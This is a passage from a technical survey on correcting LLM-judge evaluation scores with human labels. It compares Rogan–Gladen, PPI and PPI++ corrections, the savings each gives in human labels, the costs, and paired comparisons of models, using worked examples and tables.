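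However, these judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. At win rates near one-half, the usual interval based on 41 to 49 human votes alone is about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. Even the best correction therefore seems to have been no improvement over using only the human votes.

The Rogan–Gladen method extends to several grades. The evaluator records how often the judge gives each grade to outputs of each true grade, then inverts this confusion matrix to estimate the true counts. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers on a six-point scale with a judge that favoured the middle grades. The judge gave "weak accept" to 312 papers when the true number was 250. A correction based on 200 labels reduced this to 265 but raised the standard error from 2 to 12. With six grades, the evaluator must estimate 30 separate error rates, and rare grades may have almost no labels to estimate them from.

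### Intervals that include both sources of error

The raw judge average has by far the narrowest interval in the table because it reflects only the error from sampling the 10,000 outputs. The 200 labels account for 97% of the PPI estimate's variance. An evaluator who corrected the estimate but kept the judge's standard error of 0.005 would report 0.67 with an interval from 0.66 to 0.68, about a sixth of the correct width. Scoring another 90,000 outputs with the judge would reduce the correct standard error only from 0.0286 to 0.0283.

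For moderate samples, a 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate. They also make a similar addition to the judge's acceptances and shift the centre of the interval slightly. In the example, the interval is still 0.56 to 0.74. In their simulations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labels, the adjusted intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw average almost never did, except near the accuracy where the judge's errors cancel. Chen and colleagues calculate intervals on the logit scale, log(θ/(1 − θ)), which keeps both ends between 0 and 1.

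Resampling is an alternative when the estimand has no simple variance formula. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) describes a method that repeatedly resamples both datasets with replacement and recalculates the estimate each time. The spread of these estimates includes both sources of error. A preliminary round of resampling can set λ. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) proposes Bayesian versions of PPI and combines some with a tuned λ.

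The variance formulas also assume independent outputs. If outputs share a source or a rater, the evaluator needs clustered standard errors or a bootstrap that resamples whole groups.

### When the calibration set comes from a different population

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen despite its higher variance. Human labels are expensive, so developers often collect them once and reuse them for later versions of a model, which may be more or less accurate than the version whose outputs were labelled. If the model's accuracy changes but the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, Rogan–Gladen remains correct, apart from its small-sample bias, but PPI does not.

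The judge's average error changes with the model's accuracy even when the judge's error rates do not. Suppose the calibration set comes from a model with 70% accuracy, and the evaluator uses it to correct the judge's scores for a model with 50% accuracy. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on both models, it overestimates accuracy by 0.02 for the first and 0.10 for the second. PPI therefore subtracts 0.08 too little from the second model's score.

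A different change misleads Rogan–Gladen. Suppose the new model is also 70% accurate, but its mistakes are more convincing, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The next table gives the approximate expected estimates in both cases, using the original calibration set:

| | Accuracy falls to 0.50, same judge error rates | Accuracy stays at 0.70, specificity falls to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
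| True value of θ | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Raw judge average | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Original human labels | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| PPI | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| PPI++ and EIF | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In the first case, PPI++ does worse than the uncorrected judge because it gives more weight than PPI to the old human average of 0.70. In the second case, that average happens to be right, so PPI++ does better than PPI, and Rogan–Gladen does worse than the uncorrected judge.

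The two papers' results are therefore compatible. Chen and colleagues assume that the outputs people label are chosen at random, and under this assumption PPI++ has the lower variance. Lee and colleagues assume only that the judge is as accurate on correct outputs in one sample as in the other, and likewise on incorrect outputs. Across the two samples, PPI requires the same average error, the EIF estimator requires the same share of correct outputs at each judge score, and Rogan–Gladen requires the same judge error rates.

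The variance formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper show that, for a yes-or-no judge, averaging the human-only and Rogan–Gladen estimates, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, gives the lowest possible variance. In the example, the human-only estimate of 0.70 gets a weight of about two-thirds and the Rogan–Gladen estimate of 0.65 about one-third, so the average is 0.68, the same as with PPI++. The extra precision of PPI++ thus comes from treating the calibration set's accuracy as evidence about the new outputs, which is misleading unless the calibration set is a random sample of those outputs.

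Neither paper tests the estimators on a real change of population, which Chen and colleagues leave to future work. Lee and colleagues simulated calibration sets with accuracy ranging from 25% to 75% while the new outputs' accuracy stayed at 50%. Rogan–Gladen was unbiased throughout, but the simulation held the judge's error rates constant. Lee and colleagues also tested on Chatbot Arena, but they used random splits of the same data, so the two samples did not differ systematically.

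There is some evidence that a judge's error rates change with the models being compared. In Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4o-mini's specificity was 0.74 when Claude Opus 4 faced Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.50 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 against Qwen3-235B. Each figure is based on roughly 25 votes, so part of the variation is noise. But if the differences are real, one could not safely reuse a calibration set from one model for the next, even with the Rogan–Gladen correction.

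Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for groups of outputs, such as short and long answers. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers of any length but rejects 80% of short wrong answers and only 50% of long ones. If two-thirds of the wrong answers in the calibration set are short, the judge's overall specificity is 70%. Now suppose a new model is 70% accurate on both short and long answers, and two-thirds of its answers are long. The judge accepts 75% of all its answers, and the ordinary correction also estimates its accuracy at 75%. Correcting each group separately gives the right estimate of 70% for both. However, this method requires enough labels in each group, and it cannot correct for a difference that the evaluator has not thought of.

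The safest solution is to label a new random sample of the outputs under evaluation, in which case PPI++ is the better choice. If the evaluator cannot do this and has only an old calibration set, Rogan–Gladen is more defensible, provided there is some reason to believe the judge's error rates have not changed.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Random selection is the simplest way to build a calibration set, but it is not always the most efficient. Lee and colleagues choose how many correct and incorrect outputs to include. For an accurate judge, they show that the Rogan–Gladen interval is shortest when

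m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)].

The procedure first labels a pilot set, for example ten correct and ten incorrect outputs, to estimate the two error rates. It then uses this formula to split the remaining labels between correct and incorrect outputs. In the example, the ratio of incorrect to correct outputs is 0.449 × √3 = 0.78, so 200 labels should cover 88 incorrect and 112 correct outputs. This reduces the standard error from 0.045 to 0.043.

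The method saves fewer labels than it appears to, because people have to label outputs to find out which are incorrect. If 30% of outputs are incorrect, finding 88 incorrect ones takes about 293 labels, and the plain average of 293 random labels has a standard error of 0.027 on its own. The method makes sense if the evaluator already has labelled outputs and only needs the judge to score them. A calibration set with a chosen mix of correct and incorrect outputs also can't be used to estimate the model's accuracy, so PPI and PPI++ would be biased with such a set.

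The judge's verdicts, by contrast, are available before any labelling. An evaluator can use them to direct labels to the outputs where they will be most useful, as long as the chance of selecting each output is known. Chen and colleagues give a formula for this as an extension of the EIF estimator, although they do not test it. If π is an output's chance of receiving a human label, the estimate is

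average converted score over all outputs + (1/N) × Σ (human label − converted score)/π,

where N is the total number of outputs and the sum covers the labelled ones. As in importance sampling, the weights correct for uneven selection if every output has some chance of selection. The estimate is then unbiased, as long as the conversion does not depend on the labels in the sum.

This approach is most useful when failures are rare. Suppose the judge flags 300 of 10,000 outputs as unsafe. People would agree about 60% of the flagged outputs and would call 0.5% of the others unsafe, for a true rate of 2.3%. With 400 labels, the standard errors are:

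| Method | Flagged outputs labelled | Other outputs labelled | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, random selection | about 12 | about 388 | 0.75 points |
| PPI++, random selection | about 12 | about 388 | 0.56 points |
| Weighted estimate, chosen selection | 71 | 329 | 0.43 points |

In the last row, the number of labels for each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its human labels. Most labels still go to outputs the judge marked as safe, because that group is the largest. Labelling 329 of these outputs would reveal only one or two missed failures. Each would represent about 30 outputs, so a single label could noticeably change the estimate. The usual interval would also be unreliable.

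Evaluators must account for each output's chance of being selected for human labelling. Suppose that, in the original example, people label 100 outputs the judge accepted and 100 it rejected, and call 88 of the accepted outputs and 25 of the rejected ones correct. Weighting these shares by the judge's acceptance and rejection rates gives 0.69 × 0.88 + 0.31 × 0.25 = 0.68. If the evaluator instead treats the 200 labels as a random sample, PPI gives 0.76 and Rogan–Gladen gives 0.86. Evaluators can also make this mistake by accident, for example when a company sends people only the outputs its judge flagged.

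### Testing whether a model meets a threshold

Sometimes an evaluator needs a decision instead of an estimate, such as whether a model's failure rate is low enough for release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) develops a test for this. The test assumes that the failure rate is at least some limit, α, and certifies the model only if the data make that assumption implausible. It is designed to have at most a 5% chance of certifying a model whose failure rate is α or higher.

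Their test converts the limit into the share of outputs that the judge would flag if the failure rate were exactly α:

α′ = α × (share of failures flagged) + (1 − α) × (share of good outputs flagged).

In the example, the judge flags 31% of the 10,000 outputs. In the calibration set, it flagged 42 of 60 failures (70%) and 14 of 140 good outputs (10%). If the limit is a failure rate of 40%, then α′ = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34. The observed 31% is lower, but it has to be lower by more than chance could explain. The standard error of the comparison includes the uncertainty in both error rates:

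√(0.34 × 0.66/10,000 + 0.4² × 0.7 × 0.3/60 + 0.6² × 0.1 × 0.9/140) = 0.029.

The cutoff is 0.34 − 1.645 × 0.029 = 0.293, so the test does not certify the model. An evaluator who treated the judge's error rates as exact would calculate a cutoff of 0.332 and certify the model.

This result mainly reflects the weakness of the test. The human labels alone would be enough to certify the model, since 30% of the 200 outputs failed, below the cutoff of 34%. PPI would also certify it, with an estimated failure rate of 33% and an upper limit of 38%. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, where tests based on PPI were typically more likely to certify models that met the standard. They defend their approach by arguing that the two error rates show what is wrong with a judge and help evaluators choose a better one.

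In their abstract, Feng and colleagues claim a guarantee for samples of any size, but their theorem only bounds the chance of a wrong certification by 5% plus terms that shrink with the square root of the sample sizes. The true chance could therefore exceed 5% when the calibration set is small. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may be poor for tiny calibration sets and for rare failures, which often matter most in safety decisions. They also warn against using the calibration labels to choose the best of several judges, since the chosen judge's error rates will look better than they are.

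### Using limits on the judge's error rates

Most of the error in these corrections comes from estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the evaluator in the example knew that the sensitivity was exactly 0.9 and the specificity exactly 0.7, the standard error of the best estimate would fall from 0.026 to about 0.007. Partial knowledge, such as a probable range for each error rate, might therefore also help.

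*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) fits θ and the two error rates by maximum likelihood but restricts the error rates to chosen intervals. If an evaluator instead fixes an error rate at a wrong value, the estimate stays biased however much data they collect. In the example, assuming a specificity of 0.8 when the truth is 0.7 would raise the estimate by about 0.05. Fixing the specificity lowers the variance, but this would outweigh the bias only if the assumed value were within about 0.05 of the truth, or about 0.02 with ten times as many labels and judge scores.

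To reduce this risk, Shen and colleagues calculate the intervals from the calibration set itself. They use the middle 75% of the plausible values for each rate, so the intervals narrow as more labels arrive. In the example, the intervals are about 0.86 to 0.92 for sensitivity and 0.63 to 0.76 for specificity. Unrestricted maximum likelihood gives 0.89 and 0.73, which are inside these intervals, so the estimate remains 0.68. The limits matter only when the judge's average over the larger sample moves the fitted error rates well away from those in the calibration set.

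In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and the EIF estimator. A second version, which groups outputs by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately, reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest with few labels. The theory covers only error rates fixed in advance, but the recommended method uses each label both to set the limits and to fit the model, so the evidence for it is experimental. An evaluator with a different judge or task could check the method by simulating data with known accuracy and similar error rates.

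## How much human labelling a judge can save

PPI gives an unbiased estimate with any judge, so the judge's quality affects only how many human labels the evaluator needs for a given standard error. The best possible saving depends only on the correlation between the human labels and the judge's scores. That correlation is below one half in most published measurements, because raters are noisy and judges often make about as many mistakes as the models they evaluate.

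### The squared-correlation rule

Let ρ be the correlation, across outputs, between the human label and the judge's score. Putting the best weight λ* into the variance formula for PPI++ gives

variance = [Var(y)/m] × [1 − ρ² × n/(n + m)].

The first factor, Var(y)/m, is the variance of the estimate from m human labels alone. As the judge scores more unlabelled outputs, n/(n + m) approaches 1 and the variance approaches (1 − ρ²)Var(y)/m. Without the judge, the evaluator would need m/(1 − ρ²) labels to match the precision in this limit, so the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction ρ².

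| Correlation (ρ) | Labels saved (ρ²) | Value of each label, 1/(1 − ρ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 5.26 |

In the previous section's example, ρ² is 0.126²/(0.21 × 0.2016) = 0.375, so 200 human labels used with the judge can give the same precision as 320 without it. With 10,000 unlabelled outputs, the evaluator gets 98% of the possible reduction in variance, and with only 200 they would get half.

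The sign of the correlation does not matter. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* points out that even a metric that tends to score good outputs lower than bad ones can save labels, because λ becomes negative.

A judge with a high agreement rate can still save no labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%, even when the judge's average is unbiased. Suppose a model is 95% accurate and a judge accepts 95% of its outputs at random. The judge agrees with the labels 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, but its verdicts carry no information about which outputs are correct.

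### The limit set by rater noise

A judge cannot predict the random part of a rater's judgement. Chaganty and colleagues separate this noise from the judge's own errors. Let γ (gamma) be the annotator variance divided by the item variance, and let ρₑ be the judge's correlation with the expected human judgement. Rater noise leaves the covariance with the judge's score unchanged but multiplies the variance of the labels by 1 + γ, so

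ρ² = ρₑ²/(1 + γ).

Substituting this into 1/(1 − ρ²) gives what Chaganty and colleagues call the data efficiency, the factor by which the judge reduces the number of labels needed:

data efficiency = (1 + γ)/(1 − ρₑ² + γ).

If γ = 1, a judge with ρₑ = 0.5 has a data efficiency of 2/1.75 = 1.14, and a perfect judge, with ρₑ = 1, reaches only 2/1 = 2. The formula assumes that the evaluator knows the judge's scores but not how they convert into human ratings. Even if every score were exactly one point above the expected human rating, the evaluator would have to estimate that gap from noisy labels.

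The variances that Chaganty and colleagues measured imply these values:

| What workers judged | γ | Data efficiency if ρₑ = 0.5 | Data efficiency of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of a summary | 1.23 | 1.13 | 1.8 |
| Lack of redundancy | 0.61 | 1.18 | 2.6 |
| Overall quality | 1.00 | 1.14 | 2.0 |
| Editing needed to fix a summary | 0.36 | 1.23 | 3.8 |
| Answer correct according to any source passage | 0.95 | 1.15 | 2.1 |
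| Average correctness across passages | 0.91 | 1.15 | 2.1 |

In practice, Chaganty and colleagues reduced labelling costs by only 7% to 13% in 2018, using metrics that compared an output's words or word vectors with those of a reference text. Current language models are better judges, but the limits in the last column of the table do not depend on the judge, so replacing the metric would not raise them.

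A better formula would not help much either. Chaganty and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator has a lower worst-case variance than theirs, but leave open whether one could do better on a particular, favourable distribution. Dorner and colleagues answer this question for yes-or-no labels and verdicts. They show that PPI++ with the best weight always reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators.

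The theorems do not cover an evaluator who accepts some bias or chooses which outputs to label. Chaganty and colleagues suggest that well-calibrated confidence estimates could guide the choice of outputs. They also mention modelling individual raters, because their proof assumes that judgements of different outputs are uncorrelated.

### The limit set by the judge's ability

Now suppose the labels are correct. Dorner and colleagues' main theorem is that if a judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy, then ρ² is at most one half. The judge can therefore save at most half of the labels, however many outputs it scores.

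The theorem assumes yes-or-no labels and verdicts, outputs drawn at random, and an unbiased estimator that does not model which prompts are difficult. It also uses the agreement rate as a measure of the judge's ability. Comparing this rate with the model's accuracy is most natural when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. On two-option questions, a judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own has an agreement rate equal to its own accuracy.

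To prove the result, Dorner and colleagues fix the model's accuracy θ and the agreement rate, which leaves only the specificity q₀ to vary. The derivative of ρ² with respect to q₀ is zero at two points. One gives a correlation of zero, and the other lies outside the possible range, so the maximum must be at q₀ = 0 or q₀ = 1. In the first case, ρ² never exceeds 1/9. In the second, the judge rejects every wrong output and all its mistakes are rejections of correct ones. If its agreement rate is below two-thirds, ρ² is still at most 1/4. Above that, ρ² is largest when the agreement rate equals θ, where

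ρ² = 1 − 1/(2θ).

This approaches one half as θ approaches 1.

For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right, and a judge with 90% agreement makes 100 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct outputs. The judge then rejects 200 outputs, of which 100 are wrong and 100 are correct. Every output it accepts is correct, but a rejected output is equally likely to be correct or wrong. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge. The evaluator therefore still needs 56% of the labels, even though mistakes of this kind save the most labelling.

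Most judges make both kinds of mistake and save less. The next table shows a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 as the models it evaluates improve:

| Model's accuracy | Labels saved | Value of each label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 2.7 |
| 80% | 53% | 2.1 |
| 90% | 39% | 1.6 |
| 95% | 25% | 1.3 |
| 98% | 12% | 1.1 |

The judge agrees with the labels 90% of the time in every row. It saves less human labelling on better models because they make fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the judge's rejections are false alarms.

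#### Judges that give probabilities

A judge that reports the probability that an output is correct can save more human labels than one that only accepts or rejects. Suppose a judge gives 40% of outputs a probability of 0.98, another 40% a probability of 0.72 and the rest 0.20, and that these probabilities are accurate. Using them reduces the number of human labels needed by 40%. If the judge only accepts the first two groups and rejects the third, the saving falls to 34%, because its verdicts no longer distinguish outputs at 0.98 from those at 0.72.

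Even so, the factor-two limit remains. Dorner and colleagues replace the agreement rate with soft agreement, the average probability that the judge gives to the actual label. If the judge's probabilities s are accurate,

soft agreement = 1 − 2E[s(1 − s)] and ρ² = 1 − E[s(1 − s)]/[θ(1 − θ)].

If soft agreement is at most θ, then E[s(1 − s)] is at least (1 − θ)/2, and ρ² is again at most 1 − 1/(2θ). The bound still holds if the judge's raw scores are not accurate probabilities, because converting them into accurate ones cannot lower the correlation. However, Dorner and colleagues prove the bound in this case only for PPI, and a different unbiased estimator might do better.

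The bound also extends to judges that are better than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the model, each human label used with the judge can be worth at most 2/ε human labels used alone. In the first row of the table, the judge makes a quarter as many errors as the model, so the limit is 8, well above the actual value of 2.7.

#### Tests of the limit

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings on several benchmarks. On MMLU, where the judge's own answers served as the answer key, each label used with the judge was worth less than two labels alone, except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, they compared GPT-4's choices with the majority vote of human experts. The value of a label came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it.

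Using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B raised the savings on MMLU for every model. The value of a label rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. It stayed below two for GPT-4, which was slightly less accurate than the judge, and for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate.

A judge that is weaker overall might still be stronger on some subjects, so Dorner and colleagues also looked at each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, it did not reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of two on any subject. Claude exceeded that factor on six subjects when it judged GPT-4, which is the weaker model of the two.

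These models are all old, but the theorem compares the judge with the model it evaluates, so it also applies to a new judge and a new model. An evaluator can avoid the limit if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, for example when the judge can run a program. Dorner and colleagues also mention training a specialised judge where suitable data are plentiful.

### Telling the two limits apart

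Both limits can equal two, but for different reasons. Chaganty and colleagues' limit applies even to a perfect judge, and it rises only if human judgements become less noisy. Getting around Dorner and colleagues' limit, which applies even with perfect raters, requires a judge that makes fewer mistakes.

A second rating for some of the outputs shows which limit matters more. Suppose a pilot finds ρ² = 0.20 and the repeated ratings give γ = 1. Then ρₑ² = 0.20 × 2 = 0.40, and a perfect judge would save 1/(1 + γ) = 50% of the labels, so a better judge could more than double the current saving of 20%. If ρₑ² were already 0.90, the current judge would save 45% and a perfect one only 50%, so the evaluator should improve the question put to raters instead.

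Rater noise can be severe in preference votes. Suppose 80% of voters prefer model A's answer on half of the prompts, and 20% prefer it on the other half. The item variance is 0.09 and the annotator variance is 0.16, so a judge that predicted each prompt's vote share exactly would save only 0.09/0.25 = 36% of the votes.

### Measured savings

#### Machine translation

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* uses the squared-correlation rule to rank automatic metrics. For each pair of translation systems, it takes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores on each sentence, correlates the two across sentences, and squares the result. The average over all pairs is the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR). A PPSR of 0.15 means that the metric would save about 15% of the human annotations when comparing two systems.

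The study covers six data sets from the WMT competitions of 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 systems and 25 to 35 metrics. On five of them, the best metrics had these scores:

| Data set | Best metric | PPSR |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 0.155 |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 0.135 |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 0.093 |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 0.186 |
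| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.101 |

BLEU, an older metric that counts matching word sequences, scored between 0.003 and 0.014 on the first four. On the English–Chinese data, its average scores correlated at 0.76 with human scores across systems, yet it would save only 0.3% of the annotations. A metric can therefore rank systems fairly well and still save almost no human work.

To check PPSR, the researchers counted how many annotations a test needed to detect the true difference between two systems 80% of the time. On each of the six data sets, the correlation across metrics between PPSR and the annotations actually saved was between 0.86 and 0.99.

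On the English–German data, these savings are smaller than the metrics' performance on individual systems would suggest. MetricX had an average correlation of 0.54 with human scores within a single system, which implies a saving of at least 29% when estimating that system's mean. The saving for differences between systems was 15.5%. A likely reason is that the same sentences are often easy or hard for both systems, and predicting this shared difficulty does not help to estimate the difference between them. The English–Chinese data do not show this pattern.

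The results are weak evidence about the best current judges, because most of the metrics are small models trained to score translations. One exception is GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4 to mark errors. It had a PPSR of 0.090 on the English–Chinese data, about half that of CometKiwi. The study also does not separate rater noise from the metrics' errors, so we cannot tell how much labelling a perfect metric would have saved.

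#### Questions with an answer key

Choi and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Eight models judged one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Answer keys took the place of human labels, so there was almost no rater noise. The researchers divided the number of labels needed for a direct random check by the number needed to calibrate a judge for a correction of the Rogan–Gladen type. With unlimited judge scores, this label-efficiency ratio is

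η = θ(1 − θ)J² / [θ√(q₁(1 − q₁)) + (1 − θ)√(q₀(1 − q₀))]².

A judge saves labels if η (eta) is above 1. Only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model had an η above 1 on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro. The highest η was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its η was 0.25, so calibrating it would take four times as many labels as checking the answers directly.

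Even these figures are optimistic, because they leave out the cost of finding the ideal mix of correct and incorrect outputs for calibration.

A judge with a ratio below 1 can still be useful. In large samples, PPI++ matches the best weighted average of the human-only and Rogan–Gladen estimates, so each human label used with the judge is worth at most 1 + η human labels used alone. Claude Sonnet 5 could have saved up to 20% of the human labels for GPT-5.5. By the same calculation, at most 6 of the 112 pairs across both benchmarks could have saved more than half of the labels, which fits the limit found by Dorner and colleagues.

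#### Human preferences

Savings also appear small for votes on chatbot answers. When the win rate is near one-half and the judge chooses each side about equally often, ρ roughly equals Youden's J. The J values of 0.14 to 0.46 in Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena data therefore imply savings of 2% to 21%. Visitors' votes are noisy, and the judges may also miss what visitors value, but with only one vote per prompt, we cannot tell how much each lowers J.

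Dorner and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of PPI for model evaluation and report that the effective number of labels rarely grew by more than 50% and never by 100%. Those increases correspond to saving one-third and one-half of the labels, respectively.

A judge can save a lot of human labelling only if it makes far fewer mistakes than the model it judges, raters mostly agree, and the evaluator has many more model outputs than human labels. These conditions are more likely to hold when a strong model judges a small, cheap one on clear-cut questions than when it judges the newest model on open-ended ones.

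### Deciding whether a judge is worth its cost

So far, judge scores have been free. Choi and colleagues derive a cost boundary for the Rogan–Gladen correction, and the same method works for PPI++. Suppose a human label costs c_H and a judge score costs c_J, and let N = n + m be the total number of outputs that the judge scores. The variance formula becomes

variance = Var(y) × [(1 − ρ²)/m + ρ²/N].

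The evaluator wants to reach a given variance at the lowest total cost, c_H·m + c_J·N. The best ratio of judge scores to labels is

N/m = √[ρ²/(1 − ρ²) × c_H/c_J],

and the cost relative to human labels alone is

relative cost = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√(c_J/c_H)]².

The judge is worth using if this is less than 1. If outputs are expensive to produce, as in long tasks, c_J should include the cost of producing each extra output.

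Suppose a label costs $2, a judge score costs $0.01, and ρ is 0.5 in a pilot. The label variance is 0.21 and the evaluator wants a standard error of 0.02. Human labels alone would require 0.21/0.02² = 525 labels, or $1,050. With the judge, the cheapest ratio is 8.2 scores per label, so the evaluator needs about 410 labels and 3,350 judge scores. The total is $853, a saving of 19%.

If each judge score cost $0.20, the relative cost would be 1.05 and the evaluator would do better without the judge. The next table shows the highest judge price that still saves money:

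| Pilot correlation (ρ) | Saving if judge scores are free | Saving if a score costs 0.5% of a label | Break-even price of a score, as a share of a label's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 19% | 7.2% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 75% | 39% |

Judge prices matter most when human labels are cheap. The most expensive judge that Lukassen and colleagues tested cost about 0.7 cents per comparison. That is negligible next to a $20 expert label, but it is almost 5% of the price of a 15-cent crowd rating, and the judge would then need a correlation above 0.42 to save money.

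The pilot gives only a rough estimate of ρ. If 100 labelled outputs show a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63, so the saving with free judge scores could be between 11% and 40%. The evaluator can add the pilot labels to the calibration set if the pilot outputs were drawn at random.

Using too few labels also makes the formulas unreliable, because a small sample gives poor estimates of λ and the variance. In simulations with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.7, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* found that a test based on PPI++ reported a false difference between two equally good systems 10% to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

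Finally, someone has to write and test the judge's instructions. In the example, the judge saves $197, which would pay for only a few hours of that work. For a single evaluation, it would be simpler to buy the extra 115 labels. If the developer plans to evaluate 50 versions of the model and the correlation stays the same, the judge would save almost $10,000 in total and be worth setting up.

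## Comparing models and picking the best one

A developer who evaluates 50 versions of a model mainly wants to know which is best and by how much. Versions often differ by only a few points, so an error that hardly matters when estimating one model's accuracy can change which version appears best.

### Scoring both models on the same prompts

In a paired comparison, models A and B answer the same m prompts. The evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on each prompt and averages the differences. If the prompts are a random sample, this average is unbiased for θ_A − θ_B, and its variance is

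[Var(y_A) + Var(y_B) − 2Cov(y_A, y_B)]/m.

The covariance is positive if the two models tend to succeed on the same prompts. If each model instead answers its own random sample of m prompts, the covariance term is zero.

Suppose both models are right on 55% of prompts, only A is right on 15%, only B on 10%, and neither on 20%. A is then 70% accurate and B is 65% accurate, and the covariance is 0.55 − 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.095. With 500 prompts per model and a measured gap of 0.05, the two designs give these results:

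| Design | Variance | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts | (0.21 + 0.2275 − 0.19)/500 | 0.022 | 0.006 to 0.094 |
| Separate prompts | (0.21 + 0.2275)/500 | 0.030 | −0.008 to 0.108 |

Only the paired design shows that A is better. With separate prompts, the evaluator would need 884 outputs per model to get the same standard error. Pairing can also reduce the number of labels needed, because when two versions give identical answers to a prompt, the difference is zero and nobody has to judge it. Pairing increases the variance only if the covariance between the models' scores is negative, for example if one model is good at maths and poor at writing and the other is the reverse.

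An evaluator can combine pairing with an automated judge by applying PPI++ to the differences between two models' human scores and between their judge scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* proves that this is not always better than correcting each model on separate prompts, although it generally was on the paper's translation data. However, a judge can save a smaller share of the human labels when estimating a difference than when estimating a single model's mean.

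For MetricX in the previous section, these savings were 15.5% and at least 29%. If both systems' human scores have the same variance, pairing with this metric is still better when the two systems' scores on the same sentence have a correlation above about 0.16.

The PPI++ test gives too many false positives on small samples, so the study also proposes a permutation test for them. This test does not need the normal approximation, but it assumes that the human and metric differences are jointly symmetric around their means.

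### Correcting two models with the same error rates

To save labels, an evaluator may correct two models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them. Suppose A and B again have true accuracies of 0.70 and 0.65. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 on both, but B's mistakes are more convincing, so its specificity is 0.7 on A and 0.5 on B. With unlimited data, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives:

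| Method | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.70 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Raw judge average | 0.72 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| Both corrected with A's error rates | 0.70 | 0.77 | −0.07 |
| Both corrected with B's error rates | 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 0.70 | 0.65 | +0.05 |

The raw averages put the models in the wrong order, and a shared correction makes the error larger. The reason is that the specificity cancels when we subtract one corrected score from the other, which leaves

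corrected gap = (p_A − p_B)/J.

Since J is below 1 for an imperfect judge, applying the same correction to every model enlarges the raw gap between them. As long as J is positive, the correction keeps the models in the same order, so it cannot fix a ranking that the judge got wrong.

If the judge scores 10,000 separate outputs from each model and people label 200 of model A's, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.09 to −0.04, so the evaluator would conclude with high confidence that the worse model is better.

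Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the bias for a model that borrows another model's error rates. If Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the model's own sensitivity and specificity minus the borrowed ones, and J comes from the borrowed rates, then

bias = [θΔq₁ − (1 − θ)Δq₀]/J.

For B in the example, this is −0.35 × (−0.2)/0.6 = +0.117, which raises its estimate from 0.65 to 0.77. A mismatch of the same size would cause three times as much error if J were 0.2.

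Switching to PPI does not avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that when the labels come from a different model, the PPI formula gives the right answer only if its weight is λ = 1/J, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. When the labels come from the model under evaluation, PPI++ gives a poor judge little weight, so it does not amplify the judge's errors.

#### Simulations and a sign reversal

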